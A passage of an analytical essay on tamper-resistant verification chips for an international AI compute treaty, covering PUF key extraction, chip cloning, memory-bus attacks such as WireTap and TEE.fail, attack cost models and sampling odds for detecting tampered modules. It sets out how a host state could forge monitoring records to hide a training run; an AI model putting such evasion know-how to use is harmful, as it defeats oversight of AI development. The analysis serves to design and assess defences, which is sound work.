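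Physical cloning would be a laborious way to forge many identities. If the second chip's cells start up at random, about half will already match, so copying a 256-bit response would take around 128 successful edits (and more in practice, since error correction needs extra cells). The host could avoid this work. *Polynomial Bounds for Learning Noisy Optical Physical Unclonable Functions* (2023) notes that an attacker who has a model of a PUF can simply encode it in a separate chip. A remote verifier sees only signatures, so it cannot tell whether a key came from mismatched transistors or from numbers stored in ordinary memory.

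All these chips are older than any a treaty would likely use, and a smaller node does help here. The laser that read the 180 nm chip had a wavelength of 1,300 nm, and an ordinary microscope lens can focus it to a spot about 930 nm wide. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a memory cell is about 2,200 nm wide at the 180 nm node but only 340 nm wide at the 28 nm node, where the same spot would blur several cells together. A silicon immersion lens would shrink the spot to about 220 nm, which is narrower than the smaller cell but not by much.

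However, shrinking the cells would not make an SRAM PUF sensitive to tampering. The Berlin group found that they could remove as much as 99 per cent of the chip's thickness without changing the response. Helfmeier and colleagues attribute this to manufacturers' requirement that a PUF give the same response across temperatures, because the engineering that keeps the response stable also makes it insensitive to tampering. They add that the host can bypass the PUF by probing the registers that hold the key while the chip uses it. *Feasibly clonable functions* (2013) concludes that SRAM PUFs improve only marginally on ordinary key storage.

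### What later PUFs changed

One line of later work made the response more stable. An oxide-breakdown PUF applies a high voltage to two identical transistors until the insulating film in one of them breaks down, and the bit is set by which one broke. Because the damage is permanent, the chip needs little or no error correction. The designers also kept the damage slight, and they and others claimed that broken and unbroken transistors look the same under an electron microscope.

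Saraza-Canflanca, Fodor and colleagues checked this on a PUF from a commercial 28 nm process. They had a laboratory strip off the metal layers and image the contacts, then compared the brightness of the two transistors in each pair. They read 1,503 of 1,504 bits correctly. When they set aside the seven pairs that were too similar to judge, every remaining bit was correct, so an attacker would have had at most 2⁷ = 128 keys to try. Although they studied a single sample, and the method depends on the transistors having contacts in the right places, this is still the best evidence that using a 28 nm process does not by itself hide a key.

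Other designs combine methods. Synopsys' *The Competitive Advantage of SRAM PUF Technology* announces a product that encrypts everything in the one-time memory with a key derived from an SRAM PUF, and cites IOActive's reading of the Raspberry Pi chip as a reason for it. The host would then need both the stored bits and the start-up pattern. It would have to read the pattern first, because that requires power and reading the stored bits destroys the chip. It could also wait for the chip to decrypt the stored key and then probe the wires.

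Coating PUFs address the criticism of SRAM PUFs more directly. Sensors in the chip measure the electrical properties of its protective coating, and the chip derives its key from these measurements. Drilling through the coating changes the measurements and so destroys the key. Helfmeier and colleagues regard this kind of design as a possible solution because the key depends on the chip being intact. However, the design protects only the side of the chip that the coating covers, and a coating sensitive enough to reveal a narrow hole might also change with age.

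| Storage | Physical trace of one bit | Size of the trace | Nodes at which researchers read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuse | Burnt strip of metal or polysilicon | 700 nm in a 1970s memory; smaller now but still visible | many |
| Antifuse | Break in an insulating film | film as thin as 1 nm | 40 nm |
| Flash | Trapped charge | under 1,000 electrons in modern chips | 350 and 210 nm |
| SRAM PUF | Imbalance between matched transistors | no separate mark | about 600 and 300 nm; 180 nm |
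| Oxide-breakdown PUF | Break in one film of a pair | similar to an antifuse | 28 nm |

A smaller trace does not reliably make the key safer. The nanometre-scale breaks are the smallest marks in the table, yet researchers have read them on the most advanced chips listed there, because each break changes the behaviour of something large enough to see. For flash and SRAM PUFs, smaller features probably do help, but published experiments have not reached the nodes in question.

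### Fifty racks and fifty keys

Suppose the host's data centre has 1,000 racks, each with its own module, and the host wants to hide a training run that occupies 50 of them.

A host that has look-alikes but no keys gains almost nothing, because the verifier's software rejects the first record that a look-alike signs. The host can practise on look-alikes. It can also leave one in the rack while a genuine module is in the laboratory, but the verifier will notice that validly signed records have stopped.

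One extracted key is more useful, because it lets the host forge the records for one rack. But the other 49 modules still record the run, and a forged record showing an idle rack may conflict with the neighbouring racks' records of traffic to and from it. Most of the methods in the table would also destroy the module, so an inspector who opened the rack would find an empty socket unless the host had filled it.

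Copying the design becomes useful to the host when a module does not survive key extraction, because a look-alike that holds the extracted key can replace it. The look-alike can pass any electrical test that the original could, and it can send accurate reports for months and then false ones when the host has something to hide. To hide the whole run, the host needs 50 such replacements. Its factory can make 50 chips as easily as one, but each chip needs its own key, which requires a separate extraction.

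The accessory copier had an easier job than someone copying a verification module would. IOActive points out that one extracted key allows an unlimited number of clones. Those clones work because accessories are seldom checked against a list of all those in use, but a treaty verifier can keep such a list. If every module has a different key and the verifier accepts each key for only one rack, an attacker has to extract a separate key for each module they want to impersonate.

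Recent attacks on Intel's server processors show what happens without that restriction. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes WireTap, an attack disclosed in September 2025, in which researchers obtained a signing key in less than 45 minutes using hardware that cost under $1,000. The key let them forge the reports that an Intel processor uses to prove it is running approved software. They used a forged report to join the test network of a cryptocurrency project, which then sent them one of its central secrets. The researchers tapped the memory outside the processor, so the small size of its transistors did not protect the key. They advised such networks to admit only machines that have been given permission to join.

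### Making the key at handover

The verifier has to know which keys belong to genuine modules, and the system is most vulnerable before the verifier has recorded them. Manufacturers commonly generate the key and load it into the chip, but Flashbots rejects this practice because the manufacturer can keep a copy. It prefers a chip that generates its own key from electrical noise, and suggests waiting to do this until the chip is being checked or has reached its operator, so that nobody who handled it earlier could have read the key. Ideally, a PUF would supply a second key that an attacker would also have to break.

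Existing hardware supports something close to this. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* covers an openly published security block for data-centre chips and allows some fuses to be set after manufacture, including ones that add fresh randomness. In OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, the owner can endorse a chip's identity independently of the manufacturer and keep a register of the chips it has endorsed. Under a treaty, the verifier would have to take the owner's role.

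Generating the key late doesn't protect against a host that attacks the chip afterwards, or against a chip that is already counterfeit at the handover. A look-alike from the host's factory could replace the noise source with a cipher seeded with a number the host knows. Flashbots suggests sampling the noise source to check that its output has the right distribution, but a good cipher's output would pass that test. The verifier would then register the counterfeit's key as genuine, and the host could calculate that key without opening the chip. If a whole batch were counterfeit, the host would have all its keys, which is a system-wide break.

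A host with a mature-node factory is therefore most dangerous before registration, because a look-alike can then be registered with its own key. After registration, the host has to extract the genuine chip's key for a look-alike to pass. The verifier can reduce the risk by delivering chips from a factory it trusts, or by opening a random sample of each batch, but somebody then has to watch the remaining chips until they are registered.

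The register could be part of a wider one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers an agreement under which states give an international organisation the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip on their territory, and the modules' public keys could easily be added. But a register only records where each key is supposed to be, so a device using a stolen key would still match the key's entry.

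### Fingerprints that an inspector can check

A physical fingerprint, such as an SRAM's start-up pattern, ties the entry in the register to a specific object. *Evaluation of a PUF Device Authentication Scheme on a Discrete 0.13um SRAM* tests a proposal to detect counterfeit chips by this pattern, using measurements from a real 130 nm memory instead of the proposal's theoretical model. The check is sensible against ordinary counterfeiters, who have never seen the pattern they would have to imitate. But a host that has read the pattern can program a look-alike to repeat it whenever an inspector asks.

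Optical fingerprints are harder to fake because the inspector brings the instrument. Laser light passing through a material full of randomly placed scattering particles produces a speckled image, which changes with the position and angle of the beam. *Quantifying the Sensitivity and Unclonability of Optical Physical Unclonable Functions* (2022) describes such objects as free of secrets, since they contain no key for an attacker to extract. Even if the host knows exactly what image each beam position should produce, it would still have to build a piece of material that scatters light the same way to fool an inspector who shines their own laser at the module.

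However, the fingerprint identifies the material, not the chip. If the host can move the material from a genuine module to a look-alike, the inspector will see the expected speckles on a substituted chip. The material therefore has to be bonded so that removing it spoils the pattern. The check also requires a visit, so it cannot authenticate the records that arrive between visits.

### Revoking a stolen key

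Once the verifier learns that a key has been stolen, it can remove the key from the register and refuse any later record signed with it. In TEE.fail, a successor to WireTap that also works on newer processors, researchers set up a bot that produced fake reports with a genuine Intel key. Intel responded by updating its lists of revoked certificates, but warned that the checking tool supplied with the bot would still accept the fakes because it used an old saved copy of the list. A treaty would have few verifiers, so keeping their lists current should be manageable.

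Knowing when to revoke would be much harder. Intel acted because the researchers published what they had done. A host state would keep its theft secret, and a well-forged record looks exactly like a true one. If the verifier did find out, it would also have to decide how far back to distrust the module's records, usually without knowing the date of the theft. The host might accuse the verifier of revoking good keys to make it look non-compliant, so the parties would need to agree in advance on what evidence would justify revocation.

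The parties could also replace every module, and with it every key, on a schedule, without needing evidence of tampering. Flashbots mentions schemes that stop treating hardware as secure after a fixed lifetime. To prevent forged records entirely, that lifetime would have to be shorter than the time the host needs to extract a key. Zonenberg and colleagues needed about two days per chip once they had worked out the method, and nobody is likely to replace every module in a data centre that often. Yearly replacement would still force the host to repeat all 50 extractions each time.

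## What the attack costs a state that holds the device

Fifty key extractions a year would be too expensive for most criminals, but a state might hardly notice the cost. If so, the saving from larger transistors makes little difference. The argument's third premise is that this saving matters to a state. Whether it does depends on what the host already has, how many modules it must attack and what it would gain.

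### What the host has that a criminal lacks

When Russian inspectors visited the United States in the early 2000s, their hosts showed them a green light on a radiation detector instead of letting them examine warhead components directly. According to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*, one inspector said this proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery. Alex Glaser, who later helped build the Apple IIe prototype, explains that a state can always get a green light if it owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the inspection environment. A treaty can stop the host from building the machine, but the host will still own the monitored computers and control the room.

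The host also has lawful custody of the chip, so it can keep a module for years, whereas someone who steals a bank card has to work quickly before the owner cancels it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* assumes that, in the worst case, a government and all its domestic companies work together. The host could then call on the data centre's operator, the country's chip factories and the failure-analysis laboratories where chipmakers look for faults in their own products.

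Both states and criminals can get the equipment. *Tamper Resistance* reports that, in about 2019, anyone could rent an ion beam for about $100 an hour, and Chinese firms would reverse-engineer a chip for 30 cents a gate. At that price, recovering the circuit of a typical smart card with 100,000 gates costs $30,000. Skilled engineers were harder to find, but a state can employ them for years.

A state can also tolerate more uncertainty than a business. According to an earlier edition of the same textbook, from about 2007, breaking a good smart card could take a year and cost over a million dollars, with no certainty of success. Someone who sells forged cards might give up at that prospect, but a state can pay several teams to try different methods at once.

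Finally, the host can practise in secret. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* points out that the host can test attacks on replicas and use only the reliable attacks on real equipment, though these must still get past every layer of defence each time. A mature node makes practice easier because the host's own factories can make the replicas. If only a rival's factories could make the chip, the host would have to practise on genuine chips, which are harder to replace.

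### How evaluators score an attack

Laboratories that certify smart cards in the European Union rate the difficulty of an attack in points. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the method. Evaluators score each of five factors twice, once for finding the attack and once for repeating it on another chip with instructions from the first attempt, and add up the points.

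| Factor | Points for finding the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (under an hour) to 6 (over four months) | 0 to 10 |
| Expertise | 0 (none) to 7 (experts in several fields) | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the chip | 0 (public) to 9 (known to a few individuals) | 0 to 5 |
| Access to samples | 0 (fewer than 10) to 3 (more than 100) | 0 to 6 |
| Equipment | 0 (none) to 7 (several kinds of bespoke equipment) | 0 to 8 |

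Equipment normally counts as bespoke if it costs more than €200,000, and ENISA gives the ion beam as an example. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards body for secure chips, a total of 16 to 20 points means that a chip resists attackers with "basic" potential, and 25 to 30 points means that it resists attackers with "moderate" potential.

The separate score for repeating an attack corresponds to the difference between breaking one device and breaking the whole system. If every chip contains the same master key and the attacker has already found it, ENISA awards no points for repeating the attack, because the instructions can include the key.

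An invented example shows how much publishing the design and changing the node size might affect the score. Suppose one expert with an ion beam needs fewer than ten samples and more than a month to find out how to extract the device key. Repeating the attack takes less than a month per chip at 28 nm and less than a week at 130 nm. If the design is secret, the expert also needs documents that ENISA would class as critical. Each figure in the table combines the points for finding and repeating the attack.

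| Factor | Secret design, 28 nm | Published design, 28 nm | Published design, 130 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Expertise | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Knowledge of the chip | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Access to samples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 31 | 29 |

Publishing the design removes six points, while moving to the older node removes two. The gap in repetition time is a guess, but even a drop from over a month to under a day would remove only five points. The equipment score stays the same because the attacker needs an ion beam at both nodes.

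However, the method may overstate the value of secrecy. *Tamper Resistance* says that almost none of the real attacks on smart cards used inside information, and that most began with a card bought in a shop. Publication might therefore save the host some months of reverse engineering without enabling an attack that was otherwise impossible.

The scores for expertise and equipment don't fall when the attacker is a state, since the work is the same. They just stop being much of an obstacle, because the state already employs the experts and owns the instruments. Access to samples changes more. ENISA considers an attack impractical if it uses up too many of the chips that the manufacturer will make. When that number is *n*, the limit for finding an attack is:

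limit = *n* ÷ (1 + (log₁₀ *n*)²)

For 1,000 modules, the limit is 1,000 ÷ 10, or 100 samples. A host that can make its own replicas can ignore this limit, at least while developing the attack.

ENISA's treatment of time also suits a bank better than a treaty. In its example, an issuer deactivates a card's individual key within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week is useless, but the host will not report its own theft. Evaluators are also unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a chip, and the scale has no steps beyond four months, while the host may have years.

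Repeating the attack remains difficult even for a state. The host can ruin any number of replicas, but each genuine key exists in only one module. If the attempt on that module fails, the host may lose the key permanently. So if a finer node makes failure more likely, it helps the verifier, and the host cannot fully offset that by spending more.

### Fixed costs and costs per chip

The two parts of ENISA's score suggest a simple way to estimate what the host would spend:

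total cost = cost of developing the attack + number of modules × cost per module

The development cost, which the host pays once, covers reverse engineering, practice chips and failed methods. The cost per module covers instrument time and skilled labour for each extraction. Suppose development costs $5 million for either chip, and each extraction costs $20,000 on the older chip and $100,000 on the newer one. These figures are assumptions, not experimental estimates.

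| Modules attacked | Total at $20,000 each | Total at $100,000 each | Saving from the older node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.02 million | $5.1 million | $80,000 |
| 50 | $6 million | $10 million | $4 million |
| 1,000 | $25 million | $105 million | $80 million |

The older node reduces the cost of the attack by less than 2 per cent for a single module, which no state would care about, but by about three-quarters for a thousand modules. Node size therefore matters mainly when the host must repeat the attack many times. Repetition costs more than development once the host attacks more than 50 modules at $100,000 each, or more than 250 at $20,000 each.

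Real attacks have cost less than assumed here. The reverse engineering behind Tarnovsky's break would have cost about $200,000 commercially, and Zonenberg and colleagues could read a whole RP2350 memory for less than $9,000 in instrument and operator time. A purpose-built verification chip should be harder to attack than either target, so higher figures seem reasonable. Developing the attack would probably also cost more at the newer node. If it cost $10 million there instead of $5 million, the older node would save the attacker about $5 million even on a single module, which is still a small sum for a state.

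Time could limit the host more than money. Once Tarnovsky had a method, he needed seven hours per chip. At that rate, a single workstation running day and night would take almost ten months to process 1,000 modules, or four years if the newer node made each extraction five times as long. Ten workstations would reduce the four years to about five months, but the host would need enough experienced operators to run them all.

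The number of modules the host must attack depends on the system's design. *Tamper Resistance* says satellite-television cards attracted intensive attacks because they often shared one secret key, so a single break let pirates make many counterfeits. Breaking a bank card exposes only one account. If all the modules shared a key, the host would need to break only one to counterfeit the others.

### What the host stands to gain

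These sums are much smaller than the likely value of the monitored hardware. We also assume that each of the 1,000 racks costs $3 million with its AI processors, which makes the data centre's computing equipment worth $3 billion, excluding the building and its power supply. Attacking every module would cost 0.8 per cent of that value on the older node and 3.5 per cent on the newer one. If each rack cost $1 million instead, the attack on the newer node would cost about a tenth of what the host had paid for the hardware.

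The host may want to hide only 50 racks, worth $150 million. Extracting their keys would cost 4 per cent of that at the lower price per module and just under 7 per cent at the higher one. That difference seems very unlikely to decide whether a state breaks a treaty. The hardware's price also probably understates what is at stake, since a host would cheat to gain a military or economic lead.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* says that monitoring should cost less than 10 per cent of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent, to be politically and commercially acceptable. For the assumed data centre, those limits are $300 million and $30 million. Attacking all 1,000 modules at the higher price would cost $105 million, which is between the two. A host that can afford to run a monitored data centre can therefore probably afford to attack its monitors.

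The third premise is therefore true only in a limited sense. Large features could save the host tens of millions of dollars when every module needs a separate attack. But that saving would change a wealthy state's decision only if attacking smaller features cost more than the cheating was worth, and these figures suggest it would not.

### Cheaper than opening the chip

The host has no reason to drill into a chip if it can get what it wants another way. In 2025, researchers published three attacks, including WireTap and TEE.fail, on confidential computing, a set of processor features that encrypt a program's memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. All three used the connection between the processor and its memory.

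| Attack | Type of product | Equipment cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Server processors with DDR4 memory | $50 | Attackers could corrupt or replay encrypted memory |
| WireTap | Server processors with DDR4 memory | under $1,000 | Researchers obtained a signing key and forged reports |
| TEE.fail | Server processors with newer DDR5 memory | under $1,000 | Researchers obtained signing keys, some from fully updated machines |

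According to The Hacker News (2025), Battering RAM defeated protections made by both Intel and AMD. A later Hacker News article (2025) reports that the TEE.fail researchers also used stolen keys against the confidential-computing feature of Nvidia's AI processors, which let them run AI workloads without its protection. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says the two earlier attacks concerned its third-generation Xeon server processors, and that TEE.fail extended them to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6.

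All these processors have much smaller transistors than a 28 nm chip, but this did not protect any of them from the attack. Estimates of an attack's cost can also become outdated quickly. Earlier work estimated that a similar set-up would cost around $170,000, but TEE.fail describes one built from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

These results are weaker evidence about chips designed to resist their owner. *Security Highlight* (2025), from the test equipment maker Keysight, points out that confidential computing had always excluded physical attacks from the threats it was supposed to stop. A verification chip could avoid this weakness by keeping all its sensitive data in on-chip memory.

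Keeping memory on the chip would be harder on an older node, because memory takes up more space. By the rule of thumb given earlier, the cells for one megabyte of static memory would cover about 21 mm² at 130 nm but only about 1 mm² at 28 nm. A designer working at 130 nm would therefore be more tempted to put memory outside the chip, which could make the system easier to attack even if nobody opened the package.

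Attackers have also bypassed strong physical protection through a device's software. The IBM 4758, a security module that banks used in the early 2000s, had the highest physical security rating the US government then awarded. *Tamper Resistance* recounts that a Cambridge group studied it from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way to attack the hardware. But the group found that flaws in the banking software most of its users ran let a programmer extract keys or customers' PINs by sending the module a series of permitted commands.

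Another option is to steal the keys before they reach the chips. Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, revealed that the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ had hacked the systems that the card maker Gemalto used to load keys into SIM cards, and had copied the keys for millions of cards. Physical protection on the cards would not have helped, and the agency did not have to repeat the attack for each card. Generating the device key inside the module at handover would block this route, but the case shows that a state is likely to look for a single operation that yields every key before it considers attacking devices one by one.

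### A security standard for states

Asking for one level of tamper resistance against every attacker makes little sense. In 1991 IBM divided attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. *Tamper Resistance* describes this classification as somewhat dated, since outsiders can now rent equipment that only funded organisations used to have.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, proposes a similar division for chips that enforce or verify rules on AI.

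| Attacker | Likely methods | Standard the hardware should meet |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial firms | Changing software, disguising workloads, exploiting flaws in licence checks | Cheating costs more than complying |
| Well-resourced groups that are not states | Power and electromagnetic measurements, voltage glitches | Cheating costs more than complying |
| States | Ion-beam editing, probing, complete reverse engineering, sabotage of the supply chain | An attack leaves evidence that others can find later |

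For states, Ansari takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. Its inspectors can make it hard for a government to hide that it has diverted nuclear material, though they can't physically stop it from doing so. By this standard, inspectors must be able to tell that somebody has broken a verification chip, either from the chip itself or from inconsistencies in the register of chips, but breaking it doesn't have to cost more than the host can pay.

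Ansari also argues that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for states, but the paper gives no cost estimate to support this. At the higher assumed price of $100,000 each, attacking 5,000 modules would cost $505 million, while the racks they monitored would be worth $15 billion. That cost is not obviously implausible for a state that had already bought the racks. A shortage of operators, or the difficulty of moving thousands of modules through a laboratory unnoticed, seems more likely than the cost to stop a state.

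The paper's claim that supply-chain sabotage is the more serious threat from states is more convincing. One backdoor would work for a whole production run, so the cost per module would be close to zero.

### States with fewer laboratories

So far the host has been a state with its own chip industry, but a treaty might have many parties, some with few specialists and no advanced factories. For them, the choice of node could determine whether an attack is possible at all. *Tamper Resistance* says ion beams are common in university physics and materials laboratories, so a less equipped state could probably get access to one.

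Finding someone who can use the equipment well enough would be harder. ENISA says that few people have the experience to operate it efficiently, and that customers often have to hire the operator along with the machine. A competent university team might succeed at 130 nm after ruining some practice chips, but it could fail every time at 28 nm, where even EAG's commercial operators need special techniques to reach most targets. The state could hire foreign specialists or ask an ally for help, but then more people would know about the violation.

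The $5 million development cost would also matter more to a state with only a few monitored racks. If it wanted to hide five of them, worth $15 million at the assumed price, the attack would cost about a third of their value at either node. The development cost would deter such a state more than the cost of repeating the attack, and a smaller node would add to that deterrent if it made development harder.

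The same states gain most from chips that are easy to inspect, so a 130 nm chip would give them a better chance of both checking the hardware and breaking it. Moving to 28 nm would make breaking it harder, but only if the designers had also blocked attacks that bypass the silicon. Otherwise, a state that can't afford an ion-beam laboratory could still attack the device with $1,000 worth of second-hand equipment.

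## Whether the tampering would be detected

A state that has the means to attack its verification chips may still hold back if it expects the verifier to find out. The argument's fourth premise is that the verifier would not find out. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) distinguishes locks, which delay or discourage intruders, from seals, which don't keep intruders out but leave evidence of entry. To defeat a seal, an intruder has to reseal it or fit a counterfeit without the inspector noticing. Tearing it off doesn't work, because the inspector will notice that it is missing. Shields and fine wiring provide tamper resistance, as locks do. If the chip also has tamper evidence, the host must return it to service looking untouched.

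### An adversary that does not want to be caught

Cryptographers have studied a party in much the same position as the host, in protocols that let people who distrust each other compute a joint result without revealing their private data. Designers used to assume that a dishonest participant was either "semi-honest", following the rules while trying to learn secrets, or "malicious", willing to do anything. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, added the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They believe this describes many political and diplomatic settings.

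Their definition includes a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a cheating strategy would succeed with probability *p*, the honest parties must catch the cheat with probability at least ε × *p*. In one of their protocols, a party prepares several scrambled copies of a circuit, and the other party opens all but one to check them, then uses the last. With ten copies, someone who spoils one escapes only if that copy is left unopened, so ε is about 0.9. Destroying a sample of chips to judge the rest follows similar logic, but a verifier can't destroy all but one of 10,000 chips.

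Applied to a treaty, the covert model says that the host is deterred when:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from cheating

If the host keeps its gain even when caught, the penalty needed to deter tampering depends on the chance of detection. At 95 per cent, the penalty need be only slightly larger than the gain. At 0.6 per cent, it must be about 167 times the gain. Aumann and Lindell define a stronger form of security in which a cheater who is caught learns nothing, which deters better. A treaty usually can't provide that, because inspectors who find altered chips a year later cannot take back a model that the host has already trained and copied.

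Aumann and Lindell do not assume that adversaries will avoid being caught no matter what. A host that is about to leave the treaty, or that expects a decisive military lead, might tamper even if it had a 95 per cent chance of being caught.

### What each attack leaves behind

Whether an inspector can catch the host depends partly on what the attack does to the chip.

| Attack | Evidence on the chip | Could imaging a recalled chip reveal it? |
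|---|---|---|
| Circuit edit, or probing through a drilled hole | A hole, cut wires or added metal | Probably |
| Substitution of a look-alike | Differences in circuits, materials or fingerprint | Depends on the quality of the copy |
| Laser fault | An opened package, often thinned silicon | Probably |
| Voltage or electromagnetic fault | Little or none | Probably not |
| Power measurement | None | No |
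| Key taken from a chip reported as failed | None on the chips still in service | No |

A laser attack may leave less evidence on a chip with larger transistors. Below 65 nm, the attack requires thinning the silicon, which an inspector could measure. At 130 nm, the host may be able to leave the silicon at its original thickness, although it would still have to open the package.

If an attack leaves no marks on the chip, the verifier needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a camera that might record a technician attaching equipment to a rack. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says that reasonable assurance would probably require some combination of tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms on the chips and on-site inspectors. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and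 colleagues (2024) likewise consider no single method foolproof and want the strengths of some to cover the weaknesses of others.

### Looking at the chip a second time

The main reply to the argument about transistor size is that wires large enough to edit easily should also make the edits easy for the verifier to see. After the chips have been in service, the verifier can recall some modules, take them apart and compare them with the agreed layout, or with unused chips it has kept from the same batch.

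This inspection is in some ways easier than the one before delivery. A host editing a finished chip with an ion beam can't add the look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues found, because only a factory can print them. To use them, the host would have to substitute a whole chip from its own factory. Most front-side edits also leave marks in the metal layers, which are relatively cheap to examine. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, just above the transistors, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

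The inspector should photograph and measure the silicon before removing any of it from the back of the chip. Removing it at the start, as Puschner and colleagues did, would destroy the evidence of an attack from that side.

Large features save imaging time only if something other than the circuit's area, such as the number of external connections, sets the size of the chip. An inspector who wants ten pixels across each of the finest wires needs about 22 times as many pixels per square millimetre at 28 nm as at 130 nm, but the same circuit fits into roughly one twenty-second of the area, so the total number of pixels hardly changes.

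The hole from a front-side edit also does not shrink in proportion to the wires, so an inspector may be able to find one 200 nm wide in the upper layers without resolving the finest wiring below. Recalling chips for inspection therefore seems useful at any mature node, and it gives only a modest reason to prefer 130 nm to 28 nm. Puschner and colleagues looked for changes made in a factory, so their results do not show how often inspectors would find an ion-beam edit, particularly one the operator had tried to conceal.

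### Sixty chips out of ten thousand

As with inspection before delivery, the verifier can examine only a sample. If the host has altered a fraction *f* of the chips and the verifier examines *n* chosen at random, the chance of including at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Suppose a treaty covers 10,000 verification chips and the host has altered 5 per cent of them. A random sample of 60 chips has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip, because the chance that all 60 are untouched is 0.95^60, or about 0.05. If the host has altered only one chip, the chance of including it falls to 60 ÷ 10,000, or 0.6 per cent.

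| Altered chips out of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 60 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | about 60 |
| 100 | 45% | about 300 |
| 10 | 6% | about 2,600 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 9,500 |

For a given share of altered chips, the total number of chips hardly affects how many need to be sampled. In the data centre with 1,000 modules, where the host wants to hide 50 racks, a sample of 60 chips again has about a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one. At the same 36 hours per chip, a single microscope would take 90 days to photograph one layer of each, and longer if it also imaged the metal layers.

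Inspectors may also fail to recognise an altered chip in their sample. If they recognise only seven in ten, the chance of detection in the 5 per cent case falls from 95 to 88 per cent, and the verifier needs about 85 chips to bring it back to 95. Feature size affects the calculation only through this recognition rate, and a larger sample can make up for a moderate loss of accuracy.

The number of chips the host has to alter matters far more. If every module has its own key and the host must tamper with 500 of them, a sample of 60 is a serious deterrent. If one extracted secret defeats the whole system, the host needs to tamper with only one chip, and any practical sample would probably miss it. The fourth premise is therefore probably false for a large campaign of circuit edits and probably true for a system-wide break. A smaller node would not change either conclusion much.

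The share of chips the host needs to alter may also shrink over time. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes inspecting samples of AI chips to detect large training runs, notes that inspectors will need more samples as chips become more powerful and algorithms more efficient. If new processors let the host do the same training in 25 racks instead of 50, the altered share of the 1,000 modules falls to 2.5 per cent and the required sample roughly doubles, to about 120.

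Repeated sampling helps because an edit stays in the chip. If ten chips out of 10,000 are altered, one yearly sample of 60 has a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and five such samples have about a 26 per cent chance. The verifier must choose the chips unpredictably and collect them quickly, because a host with a week's notice of which modules will be taken can replace them with untouched ones, if it still has any. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* similarly argues that a model's weights must be recorded at random times, or the developer could load fake weights just before each recording.

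### Failed, spare and missing modules

Sampling covers only the chips that inspectors can recall. Suppose the host removes a module, destroys it while extracting the key, and tells the verifier that the module failed. The remaining modules are genuine, so the verifier could image every one without finding anything wrong.

Revoking the key as soon as the host reports the failure would not undo earlier forgeries. The host could have extracted the key months before, forged the rack's records during a secret training run and reported the failure only afterward. It could also attack a spare whose key the verifier had already registered, then pretend to install it. And if the chips share any secret, the host could learn it from one "failed" module.

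The verifier therefore has to account for every module it has delivered:

modules delivered = in service + in storage + returned + destroyed in front of inspectors

Even one missing module matters, because the host may need only one. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking AI chips from manufacture to destruction by checking the locations and owners of random samples. That suits AI chips, because a violation would require thousands of them. But a random sample could easily miss a single missing verification module, just as it could miss a single altered one, so the verifier has to count them all.

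The treaty could require the host to return the remains of each failed module before it receives a replacement. Inspectors would check that the remains came from the right module and look for signs of drilling or delayering. If the host returned nothing, the verifier would distrust the module's records since an inspector last confirmed it was in place and intact. Spares could stay in a store that neither side can open alone, and the verifier would not register their keys until installation.

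The number of failures can also reveal cheating, but only if there are many extra failures. If 2 per cent of the 1,000 modules fail naturally each year, the verifier would expect about 20 failures, and chance alone would often move that figure up or down by four or five. Fifty extra failures in a year would therefore be obvious, but five would not. The host could also raise the natural rate by overheating the modules, so the verifier needs to see the remains of failed modules as well as count them.

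One precedent for following equipment after delivery is the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which Wasil and colleagues describe. It checks some arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after arrival. For AI chips, Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips stay there. The same cameras could watch the verification modules, though the host would also control the building around the cameras.

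### What tests of seals found

The verifier could put a tamper-evident seal on each module and check the seals instead of imaging so many chips. Baker and colleagues list tamper-evident enclosures, with routine inspection of a random sample, as one way to protect monitoring devices. But tests of existing seals give little reason to rely on them alone.

In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia report that they learned to defeat all 94 seals they studied at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Later results from Johnston and Warner, by then at Argonne National Laboratory, cover 244 designs, 19 per cent of which had some role in nuclear safeguards. The median attack took one person 43 seconds, used tools and supplies that cost $5, and took 12 minutes to devise. The averages were higher, at 1.4 minutes, $78 and 2.3 hours, so some designs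 took much more work.

Expensive seals were hardly better. Each extra dollar in price was associated with about a quarter of a second more attack time, and the correlation was close to zero. At a 2006 symposium, 71 tamper-detection specialists examined packages, some of which a college student had opened by simple methods, and their results were statistically no better than guessing.

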